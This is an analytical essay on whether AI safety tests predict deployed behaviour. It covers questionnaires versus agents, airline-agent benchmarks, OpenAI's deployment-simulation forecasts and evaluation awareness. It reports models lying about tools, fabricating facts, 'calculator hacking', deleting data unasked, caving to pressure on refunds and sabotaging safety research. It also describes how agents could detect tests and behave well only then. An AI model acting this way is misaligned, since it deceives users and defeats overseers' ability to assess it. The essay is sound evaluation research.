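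In the formula, behaviour depends on the scaffold and the context, but the formula doesn't specify how much, and Gringras's averages suggest that the dependence is sometimes slight. Concluding from the formula that tests of a model are useless would repeat M. A. Smith's mistake about archaeological remains. Vishwarupe and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake, since they accept that such tests are useful evidence about the model. But they also say that evidence from a lower level, such as single answers, sets "only an upper bound" on claims about a deployed system. Their experiment contradicts this, because Claude scored far higher with the added instructions than without them.

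One of the objections they answer is that only tests of models in fixed conditions can be cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories. They propose standardising a few scaffolds and testing every model in each. This would make results easier to compare, but an evaluator would still have to show that one of the standard scaffolds resembles the one used in deployment.

Another objection is that companies already study their deployed systems directly, through usage records and experiments on users. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the company, not whether users can check what it tells them. That is fair, though companies could record other things. A more serious problem is that most of these records come too late to inform a decision about release.

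### Questionnaires and agents

The difference between answering and acting is clearest in questionnaire tests, which describe a situation and ask a model what it would do or what would be right. In one example that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep them safe and entertained, and it takes very little virtue to choose the second answer.

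They argue that anyone who infers an agent's safety from such answers makes two assumptions. One is that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. The other is that its behaviour carries over from the tested situations to the rest of the real world. Their paper concentrates on the first assumption, and gives four reasons to doubt it:

- An agent receives a stream of information from many sources, in which nobody has picked out the morally important facts. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could copy itself. An agent would have to notice the replacement in an email, among messages about lunch and the company's fire safety policy.
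- An agent builds its own course of action out of many small steps, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options.
- An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them over time.
- The scaffold changes how the model processes information, for instance by prompting it to plan or giving it access to stored notes.

Much of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability. The Game of 24 result shows that a scaffolded model can do more, but not that it will behave worse. Other findings are more directly relevant. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another, standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. They call the evidence preliminary.

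Pochampally's experiment provides a closer comparison, because the models both judged and acted in the same 48 scenarios. When judging, they saw a proposed action and chose a response. When acting, they had simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any time. Every model asked the user less often when acting, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent. The experiment can't show why, because the acting version also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission.

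Other papers also describe gaps between what models say and what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes models that can state that the solution to a coordination game is to take turns, but fail to do so when they play. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models professed a strong commitment to complying in every run, but under pressure they broke it in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Because the models all gave much the same answer, their answers did not help to predict which one would break the commitment more often.

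Questionnaires still provide some information. Each model Pochampally tested tended to act more often in the scenarios where it more often judged that it should, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. A developer could therefore use a questionnaire to find the situations in which a particular model is more likely to act. But the models that chose to act most often on the questionnaire were not the ones that acted most often with tools, so it would not help a developer choose between models. It would also have led a developer to greatly overestimate how often an agent checks with its user.

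Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a system that only chats, because answering is then the behaviour of interest and the test interaction is much closer to deployment. They also suggest testing a questionnaire meant for agents by training models to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether the questionnaire detects it. This would be worth doing, and it would require comparing the answers with what those models do in various scaffolds.

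### Comparable for which behaviour?

On Wylie's account of relevance, the behaviour being tested determines which parts of the environment a test has to match. For example, a test of how often an assistant misstates a company's baggage rules needs realistic questions, the company's documents and the right instructions. It hardly matters whether the assistant could also issue refunds.

That test is inadequate if the evaluator wants to know whether the assistant will misuse its power to issue refunds. An assistant could score perfectly on baggage rules and still give refunds to anyone who asks twice. To test for misuse, the evaluator needs to give the assistant a refund tool, some requests that the policy forbids, and customers who keep asking after being refused.

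Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo reliably completed about the same share of τ-bench's airline tasks. But on tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The overall score was a reasonable basis for comparing the models' reliability on these tasks, but not their resistance to pressure.

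In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many of which included simulated tools or users who became more insistent. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour, such as honesty, tended to do well on others. If this holds generally, a good result in one area is some evidence about the rest, which is a reason not to judge every behaviour separately.

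However, the pattern concerns differences between models, and the scenarios came from the same project and had the same model as judge, so some of the agreement may come from the method. Self-preservation was also an exception, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower overall. A general tendency of this kind could help an evaluator decide which model to examine first, but the evaluator can't use it to predict whether a particular model will refund a ticket against policy.

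### An airline test and an airline

Suppose an airline wants to put an AI agent on its website and has the agent's results from τ-bench's airline tasks. The deployment in the table is invented.

| Part of the environment | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 written tasks, such as booking, changing or cancelling a flight | Whatever passengers ask |
| Users | A model playing a customer | Passengers, some of them angry or unclear |
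| Instructions | The test's policy document | The airline's own policy |
| Tools and outside state | A simulated database | Live bookings, which staff also change |
| Memory and length | One conversation per task, with nothing carried over | Notes from earlier conversations |
| Permissions | Can change bookings and grant credits in the simulation | Can do the same for real, with staff approval for refunds above $500 |
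| Monitoring | An automatic check of the result | Staff read a sample of conversations |

The test is a reasonable start for routine changes to bookings, but the airline would have to fix it first. Kirgis and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. When they removed these, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40 percent. The airline should then replace the test's policy with its own and have people play the customers in some of the tasks, since Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers usually make the tasks easier. The test would also need a few tasks in which a seat becomes unavailable while the agent is booking it.

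The test is weaker evidence about improper refunds. The simulated customer pushes for an exception in only 13 of the 25 sound tasks, and may give up sooner than a passenger who has missed a funeral. The approval rule would stop large improper refunds, but not a long series of small ones. If word spread that the agent gives in easily, a larger share of passengers would push for exceptions.

τ-bench is close to useless for testing whether an agent will invent policies. In 2024 Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot made up a policy on bereavement fares. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends up in the right state and its replies include the required information. Neither condition rules out additional false statements, so an agent could make up a bereavement policy and still pass.

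## How well have tests predicted behaviour in deployment?

An airline that tested its agent on people instead of simulated customers would get a more believable score. The two experiments with human customers described above suggest how much the score would change. When their results are converted to failure rates, the most favourable simulation in Zhou and colleagues' experiment understated the agent's failures by a factor of about 1.6, and the one in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment understated its failures with Americans by a factor of 1.1. Both experiments measured capability, meaning whether the agent could finish the job, and the simulations' errors in predicting it were fairly modest.

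However, the participants were working through tasks that researchers had set. They had no real flights to catch, and they couldn't make requests outside the benchmark. For a stricter check, evaluators have to forecast what a system will do, release it, and count what it does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, that reliable testing before deployment has become harder. They may well be right, but evaluators can only measure how large the errors are by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

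In June 2026 OpenAI published such a comparison for its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, the researchers take a user's conversation with the old model and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, whether the conversation so far is a single question or a long exchange. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

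Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow or thinks harmful, such as hate, instructions for crimes, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty. For example, the model may present a claim as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it isn't, or say it has finished a task when it hasn't. In "calculator hacking", it uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

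The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs an earlier model's conversations, so the four releases provide three sets of forecasts.

Replayed conversations match deployment in several ways that the τ-bench airline test did not. The requests come from real users, in roughly the usual proportions. A random sample of conversation openings therefore replaces the weights in the transport formula, and evaluators don't have to decide beforehand whether "long task" is a useful category. GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

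Williams and colleagues used conversations only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and any conversation with an attached file. They also excluded the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. The main results are therefore about ordinary chat, and are much weaker evidence about agents that edit files or spend money.

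Another limit is that the simulation stops after the new model writes one turn, so it doesn't show how the user would have answered or whether a small mistake would have grown. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That is plausible for estimates of how often single replies contain hateful content, but less reassuring for an agent that refuses an improper refund twice and then gives in.

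Finally, both the forecast and the outcome are counts of what the grader flagged. If the grader misses half of all lies in both, the forecast can match the outcome exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but comparing the forecast with the outcome can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both.

### Did misbehaviour rise or fall?

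A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI usually tested for this with "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts are unrepresentative because OpenAI chose them for being difficult.

Williams and colleagues could compare deployment simulation with challenging prompts in nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. The simulation was wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

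The two methods were a little closer in accuracy than these totals suggest. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so the prompts couldn't indicate any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. It's fair to count the extremism misses, since a test that every model passes is useless for this purpose, but all three result from the same defect.

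In the 14 cases where the rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. These errors matter less, since few developers would delay a release over a rise from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000.

Before release, a developer can see how much a rate is predicted to change, but not how much it will change. In 12 of the same 27 cases, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. So a developer could have put some trust in a large predicted change, though the researchers produced two of the three sets of forecasts, those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, after those models had been in use.

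### How close were the rates?

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. Williams and colleagues mostly measure the error as a ratio:

> error = the larger of (forecast ÷ outcome) and (outcome ÷ forecast)

If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

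Over all 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its tools about 45 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who knew about such a gap would get a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is about 0.88. GPT-5.2's old rates, used as if they were forecasts for GPT-5.4, have a correlation of about 0.87 with the outcomes, and their median error is also about 1.5.

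Assuming that a new model will behave like the last one is the AI evaluator's version of the direct historical approach, in which archaeologists reason from a people to its ancestors. It costs nothing, so a more elaborate method ought to beat it. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that theirs would, and they scored each method on each category with this formula:

> loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

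Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies checked after release, and *K* is the number the grader flagged. The loss is large if the outcome was very unlikely under the forecast. When forecasts are off by the same ratio, the loss is larger for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour.

On this measure the simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. It was better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and on average. A few categories had most of the influence, as the figures for GPT-5.4 show (all are flagged replies per 100,000 turns):

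| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, while the old rate would have missed this serious deterioration. The errors in the last two rows offset that success. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Without calculator hacking, the simulation and the old rates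 would have had almost the same average loss.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. Its forecasts beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 others. Some of that contrast is automatic, because the more a rate changes, the worse the old rate is as a forecast. More usefully, the simulation could detect some large changes that nobody could have predicted from the old model alone.

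### When did the researchers make the forecasts?

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then made the simulation more realistic and registered the final set on 20 April, after the release. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day. Afterwards, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

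Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages. The *p*-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if chance alone decided which method did better in each category.

| Stage | Simulation better than old rates | Simulation better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, before release | 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.13) |
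| Second forecasts, after release but with outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

There is no good evidence at any stage that the simulation beat the old rates overall. Its advantage over the challenging prompts looked strong in the second row, but a programming error had made the prompts look worse than they were. The other mistake, a transcription error, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes favoured the simulation, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the less favourable figures. They also caution against treating the final comparison with the challenging prompts as confirmatory, because they had seen the outcomes by then.

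### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people hold different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the new model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and on openings from its own. They then made three comparisons:

- Both simulated rates come from the same model in the same test environment, so any difference between them is due to the openings.
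- The simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own openings and its real rate come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference is due to the environment.
- The simulated rate on GPT-5.2's openings and GPT-5.4's real rate differ by the whole error of the forecast.

The first two errors multiply to give the third:

> forecast ÷ outcome = (rate on old openings ÷ rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings ÷ outcome)

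These errors can also cancel out. If the old openings halve the rate and the test environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right, but only by coincidence.

The test environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to obtain replies from the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

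These two sources of error correspond roughly to Khosrowi's levels of difference. A change in the openings is mostly a change in how often certain conditions occur, such as how many users ask for sums. An evaluator can reduce this kind of error with newer conversations or better weights. An unfaithful environment changes how strongly a condition affects behaviour, or removes a causal route. If the simulated browser doesn't respond as the real one does, the model may have less opportunity or reason to use it as a calculator, however many sums users ask for. Reweighting the conversations can't correct this error, as in the invented example where long tasks were harder in deployment.

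The openings mattered surprisingly little, given that critics of testing often worry most about users changing their habits. But all these models were chatbots offered to much the same public within a few months of one another. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. Giving a chatbot the power to make purchases is such a change, comparable to the introduction of double-cropping in the Malaysian village.

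Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled openings from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

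This analysis uses GPT-5.4's real conversations, so nobody could have carried it out before the release, which is the same problem as in the extrapolator's circle. Before a release, an evaluator can replay the old model's conversations with the old model itself and compare the result with its known record. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same method would have lowered the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to about 81, further from the real 110.2. The correction works only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

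### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

These forecasts all concern kinds of misbehaviour that people had already decided to measure. Williams and colleagues also had an automated system check the simulated replies for other problems. They found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking, a new behaviour in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. The audit could detect the behaviour even if it was absent from older conversations, because the new model produced it.

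This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 turns, and their audit of real conversations found none. That conclusion assumes the audit never misses a problem that appears at least ten times in the sample, and a single success with calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption. OpenAI also estimates that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

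### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is even harder to reproduce when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems would make the test realistic, but the model could delete files or leak data during the test.

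Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools instead. They took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The imitating model wasn't convincing when it had to invent the tools' responses. The researchers then gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

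To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them. Guessing would give 50 percent. They had spent eight rounds improving the simulator, but they kept strengthening the judge as well, so the result is stronger evidence of realism than the same score against a fixed judge would be.

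Still, looking real to a judge is a formal resemblance, in Wylie's sense. A simulation might look real but leave out whatever tempts an agent to exceed its authority. It could also contain a small flaw that the judge notices but the agent ignores. A better test is whether the same model misbehaves equally often in simulation and in deployment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misalignment matched its real ones "just about, within error bars". This check is closer to a relational analogy because it compares the behaviour the simulation is supposed to predict.

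The record of the original run is also less helpful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which could become a problem as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document published with that model, reported that the judge took 42.6 percent of simulated endings for real. The judge was a newer model and the tasks were different, so the fall from 49.5 percent may have nothing to do with Astra's behaviour.

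Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, on 54,218 replayed coding tasks, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Both models had the same tasks and simulated tools, so the comparison should be more dependable than either rate alone. OpenAI treats the comparison as evidence about use inside the company. Its employees are rather unusual users, so Astra's behaviour with them may be a poor guide to its behaviour with the public.

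### Public conversations instead of private ones

Nearly everything so far depends on records that only a developer has. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to release their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with three of the newer models.

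Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent conversations. An evaluator using WildChat would have correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a model. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders relied on to detect dishonesty. Withholding that reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

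*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion article to OpenAI's summary, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the real ones was 0.65, and 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore usually tell a common problem from a very rare one, but couldn't say with much confidence whether something happens 10 or 50 times in 100,000 turns.

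The errors were concentrated where we would expect from Wylie's account of relevance. In the six misalignment categories most connected with agents, which include lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have no more than two messages from the user, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task. Yet GPT-5.1's calculator hacking did appear in the WildChat tests at about the rate seen in deployment, perhaps because sums in old chats prompt it as readily as sums in new ones.

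Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat openings to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of these models appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is accurate, because no real-world rates were available for the other companies' models to check them against. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, and that Petri's overall score may be a weaker measure of rare and serious failures than its design suggests.

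### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used the method for several releases since GPT-5.4, but the results haven't been easy to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says that its forecasts probably contained "meaningful bias". When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates differed from the real ones. OpenAI also suspected that its procedure for removing personal details was making the grader report fabricated facts where there were none. That might have affected the forecast for GPT-5.4 too, since fabricated facts was one of its worst categories.

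By July the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content when the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model. This figure isn't directly comparable to the median of 1.5 for full forecasts, because it measures only the environment, while the forecasts also include the effect of changed conversations.

To predict changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any distortion common to both would cancel out. Williams and colleagues had predicted the direction of changes in disallowed content in the same way. Comparing a simulated rate with a real one instead would be unwise. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, eight differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and only five of those eight had the direction of change right. The comparison of simulations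 predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models, would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. The only statistically significant changes it predicted were a 40 percent rise in sexual content and a drop of about 40 percent in harmful replies on mental health. With this many categories and a fairly lenient threshold for significance, one of those could easily be due to chance.

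These improvements changed the simulation so much after April that OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with how GPT-5.5 behaved. For example, in April the company estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy. In July it estimated a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from changes in how OpenAI selected and graded the replies.

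OpenAI missed a chance to repeat the blind test on a new model, GPT-5.5. It says it will prioritise such checks in future. To make them possible, it will have to keep the version of the simulation and grader that produced each forecast, and run the same grader on real conversations after the release, even if it has a better grader by then.

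## What if the system can tell a test from deployment?

Every test differs from deployment at least in being a test, and an evaluator can ignore this difference if it doesn't affect the behaviour in question. But if a model can detect a test and behaves differently when it does, an evaluator who closely matches the tasks, users, tools and permissions may still predict its behaviour in deployment wrongly. Ethnographers face a milder form of this problem when people behave more politely in front of a visitor.

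### How one cue can separate two policies

Suppose the airline builds a test of its website agent that closely matches deployment, except that every invented booking has a reference number beginning with 9 and no real booking does. One agent always follows the refund policy. Another follows it when the number begins with 9, and otherwise refunds anyone who asks twice. Both agents pass every test, and another ten thousand tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The other similarities between the test and deployment don't help, because the second agent's behaviour depends only on that first digit.

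The second agent could behave this way without trying to deceive anyone, for example if its training rewarded careful work only on tasks that looked like graded exercises. Reweighting the tests would not help, because the agent fails at different rates on the same type of request in the two settings.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, puts the problem in mathematical form. The "regime" is either evaluation or deployment, and "regime leakage" means cues that reveal which one it is. The main result limits how much a model's average loss (a number for how bad the outcomes are) can differ between the two:

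> |average loss in evaluation − average loss in deployment| ≤ *B* × √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*))

Here *B* is the largest loss any single outcome can cause, *R* is the regime (evaluation or deployment), and *Z* is everything the model sees during the interaction. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. It is zero if evaluation and deployment look exactly alike. If both regimes are equally common and *Z* always reveals *R*, it is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

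The proof starts from the fact that the model can learn the regime only from what it sees, so its actions can't carry more information about the regime than *Z* does. If they carry little, the model must take each action about as often in evaluation as in deployment. The average losses must then be close too, because no single loss exceeds *B*. With mutual information of 0.02, for example, the gap can be at most a fifth of *B*. At 0.5 the limit reaches *B*, which the gap could never exceed anyway.

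The result depends on some easily missed assumptions, including that the same action incurs the same loss in testing and deployment. Santos-Grueiro's definition of loss allows the two to differ, but the proof works only if they don't. If a mistaken refund costs nothing in a simulation and $300 in deployment, the average losses will differ even if the agent behaves identically in both. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring the action itself, for instance by counting improper refunds.

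The formula also works only if evaluation and deployment are treated as equally likely. If only 1 percent of interactions were tests, a cue that identified every test would carry 0.056 units of information. The formula would then give a limit of about a third of *B*, even though an agent could behave completely differently in tests and in deployment.

Even with these assumptions, Santos-Grueiro's result is only an upper bound, because it is derived for a worst-case agent that can exploit any cue. A real model might recognise every test and still behave the same way it would anywhere else. Evaluators have to measure what real models detect and how they respond.

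### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect a test, its statements that it is in one, and the resulting changes in its behaviour. These need to be measured separately, because a model may detect a test when asked but never consider the question while working. It may also change its behaviour because it suspects a test, without mentioning the suspicion.

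In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could detect evaluations by giving a separate copy of it a transcript and asking whether the transcript came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also had monitoring models check GPT-5.2's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

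| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting faulty grading | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
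| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the traditional test transcripts as tests. It classified simulated conversations as tests only about as often as real ones, although the simulated ones were also tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, which fits this explanation.

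The table also shows why one measurement can't stand in for another. GPT-5.2 could identify AIME transcripts almost perfectly when asked, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving the problems. (The zeros for mentioning an alignment test are less surprising, because the last four rows are tests of ability.)

To apply Santos-Grueiro's formula to these figures, suppose that tests and real conversations are equally common. The detector's answers alone then carry at least 0.56 units of information about the regime for every traditional test in the table. That raises the limit above *B*, so the theorem doesn't rule out any difference in behaviour. For simulated deployment, the answers carry almost no information, but this doesn't prove that the gap is small. The formula needs all the information about the regime in the conversation, and a better detector might find cues that GPT-5.2 missed.

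A model can become better at identifying tests while mentioning them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked after an interaction, the rate at which the model identified evaluations rose from 12.5 percent in the older version to 45.5 percent in the newer one. The rate at which it mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. An evaluator who counted only mentions would have reported that awareness fell by almost four fifths, when the rate of identification had more than tripled. These figures can't show whether the newer model considered the question less often or stopped writing its suspicions down.

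### The UK case study

The institute had already tried to find out which cues let a model recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company.

Souly and colleagues built the test on Anthropic's Petri tool, in which a second model, here Sonnet 4.5, simulates the user and the results of the tested model's tool calls. Without further constraints, the second model may produce suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They therefore added a scaffold with a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

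The scenarios differed in the purpose of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the activity (such as writing training data or choosing a monitor), whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Every scenario gave the model ways to deliberately do the work badly.

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of suspicion. Cues from the task lie in what somebody asks the model to do, and cues from the environment lie in things like an unconvincing user or a strange tool result. To separate them, they took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised each task, and ran the same tasks again in the simulation. This gave them three of the four combinations they would ideally have had:

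| | Ordinary coding tasks | Chances to sabotage safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Records of the institute's staff | None |
| Simulation | The same tasks run again | The sabotage scenarios |

They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks the models did about as well as guessing. Opus 4.5 Preview did best, at 62 percent, and most did worse than chance. Part of Opus's score may reflect a difference in style between two models rather than a difference between the environments, because the real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from the model doing the judging.

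In a second measurement, the researchers asked a model at the end of an interaction whether it had been in an evaluation. The answers were similar for real and simulated ordinary tasks, but models identified the simulated sabotage scenarios as evaluations at a high rate. Both simulations used the same scaffold, so the change of task must have had some effect. The models' explanations support this, since they often referred to how sensitive the situation was.

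Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. A mention doesn't mean the model concluded it was being tested, and models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, so its rate of zero isn't comparable with the others.

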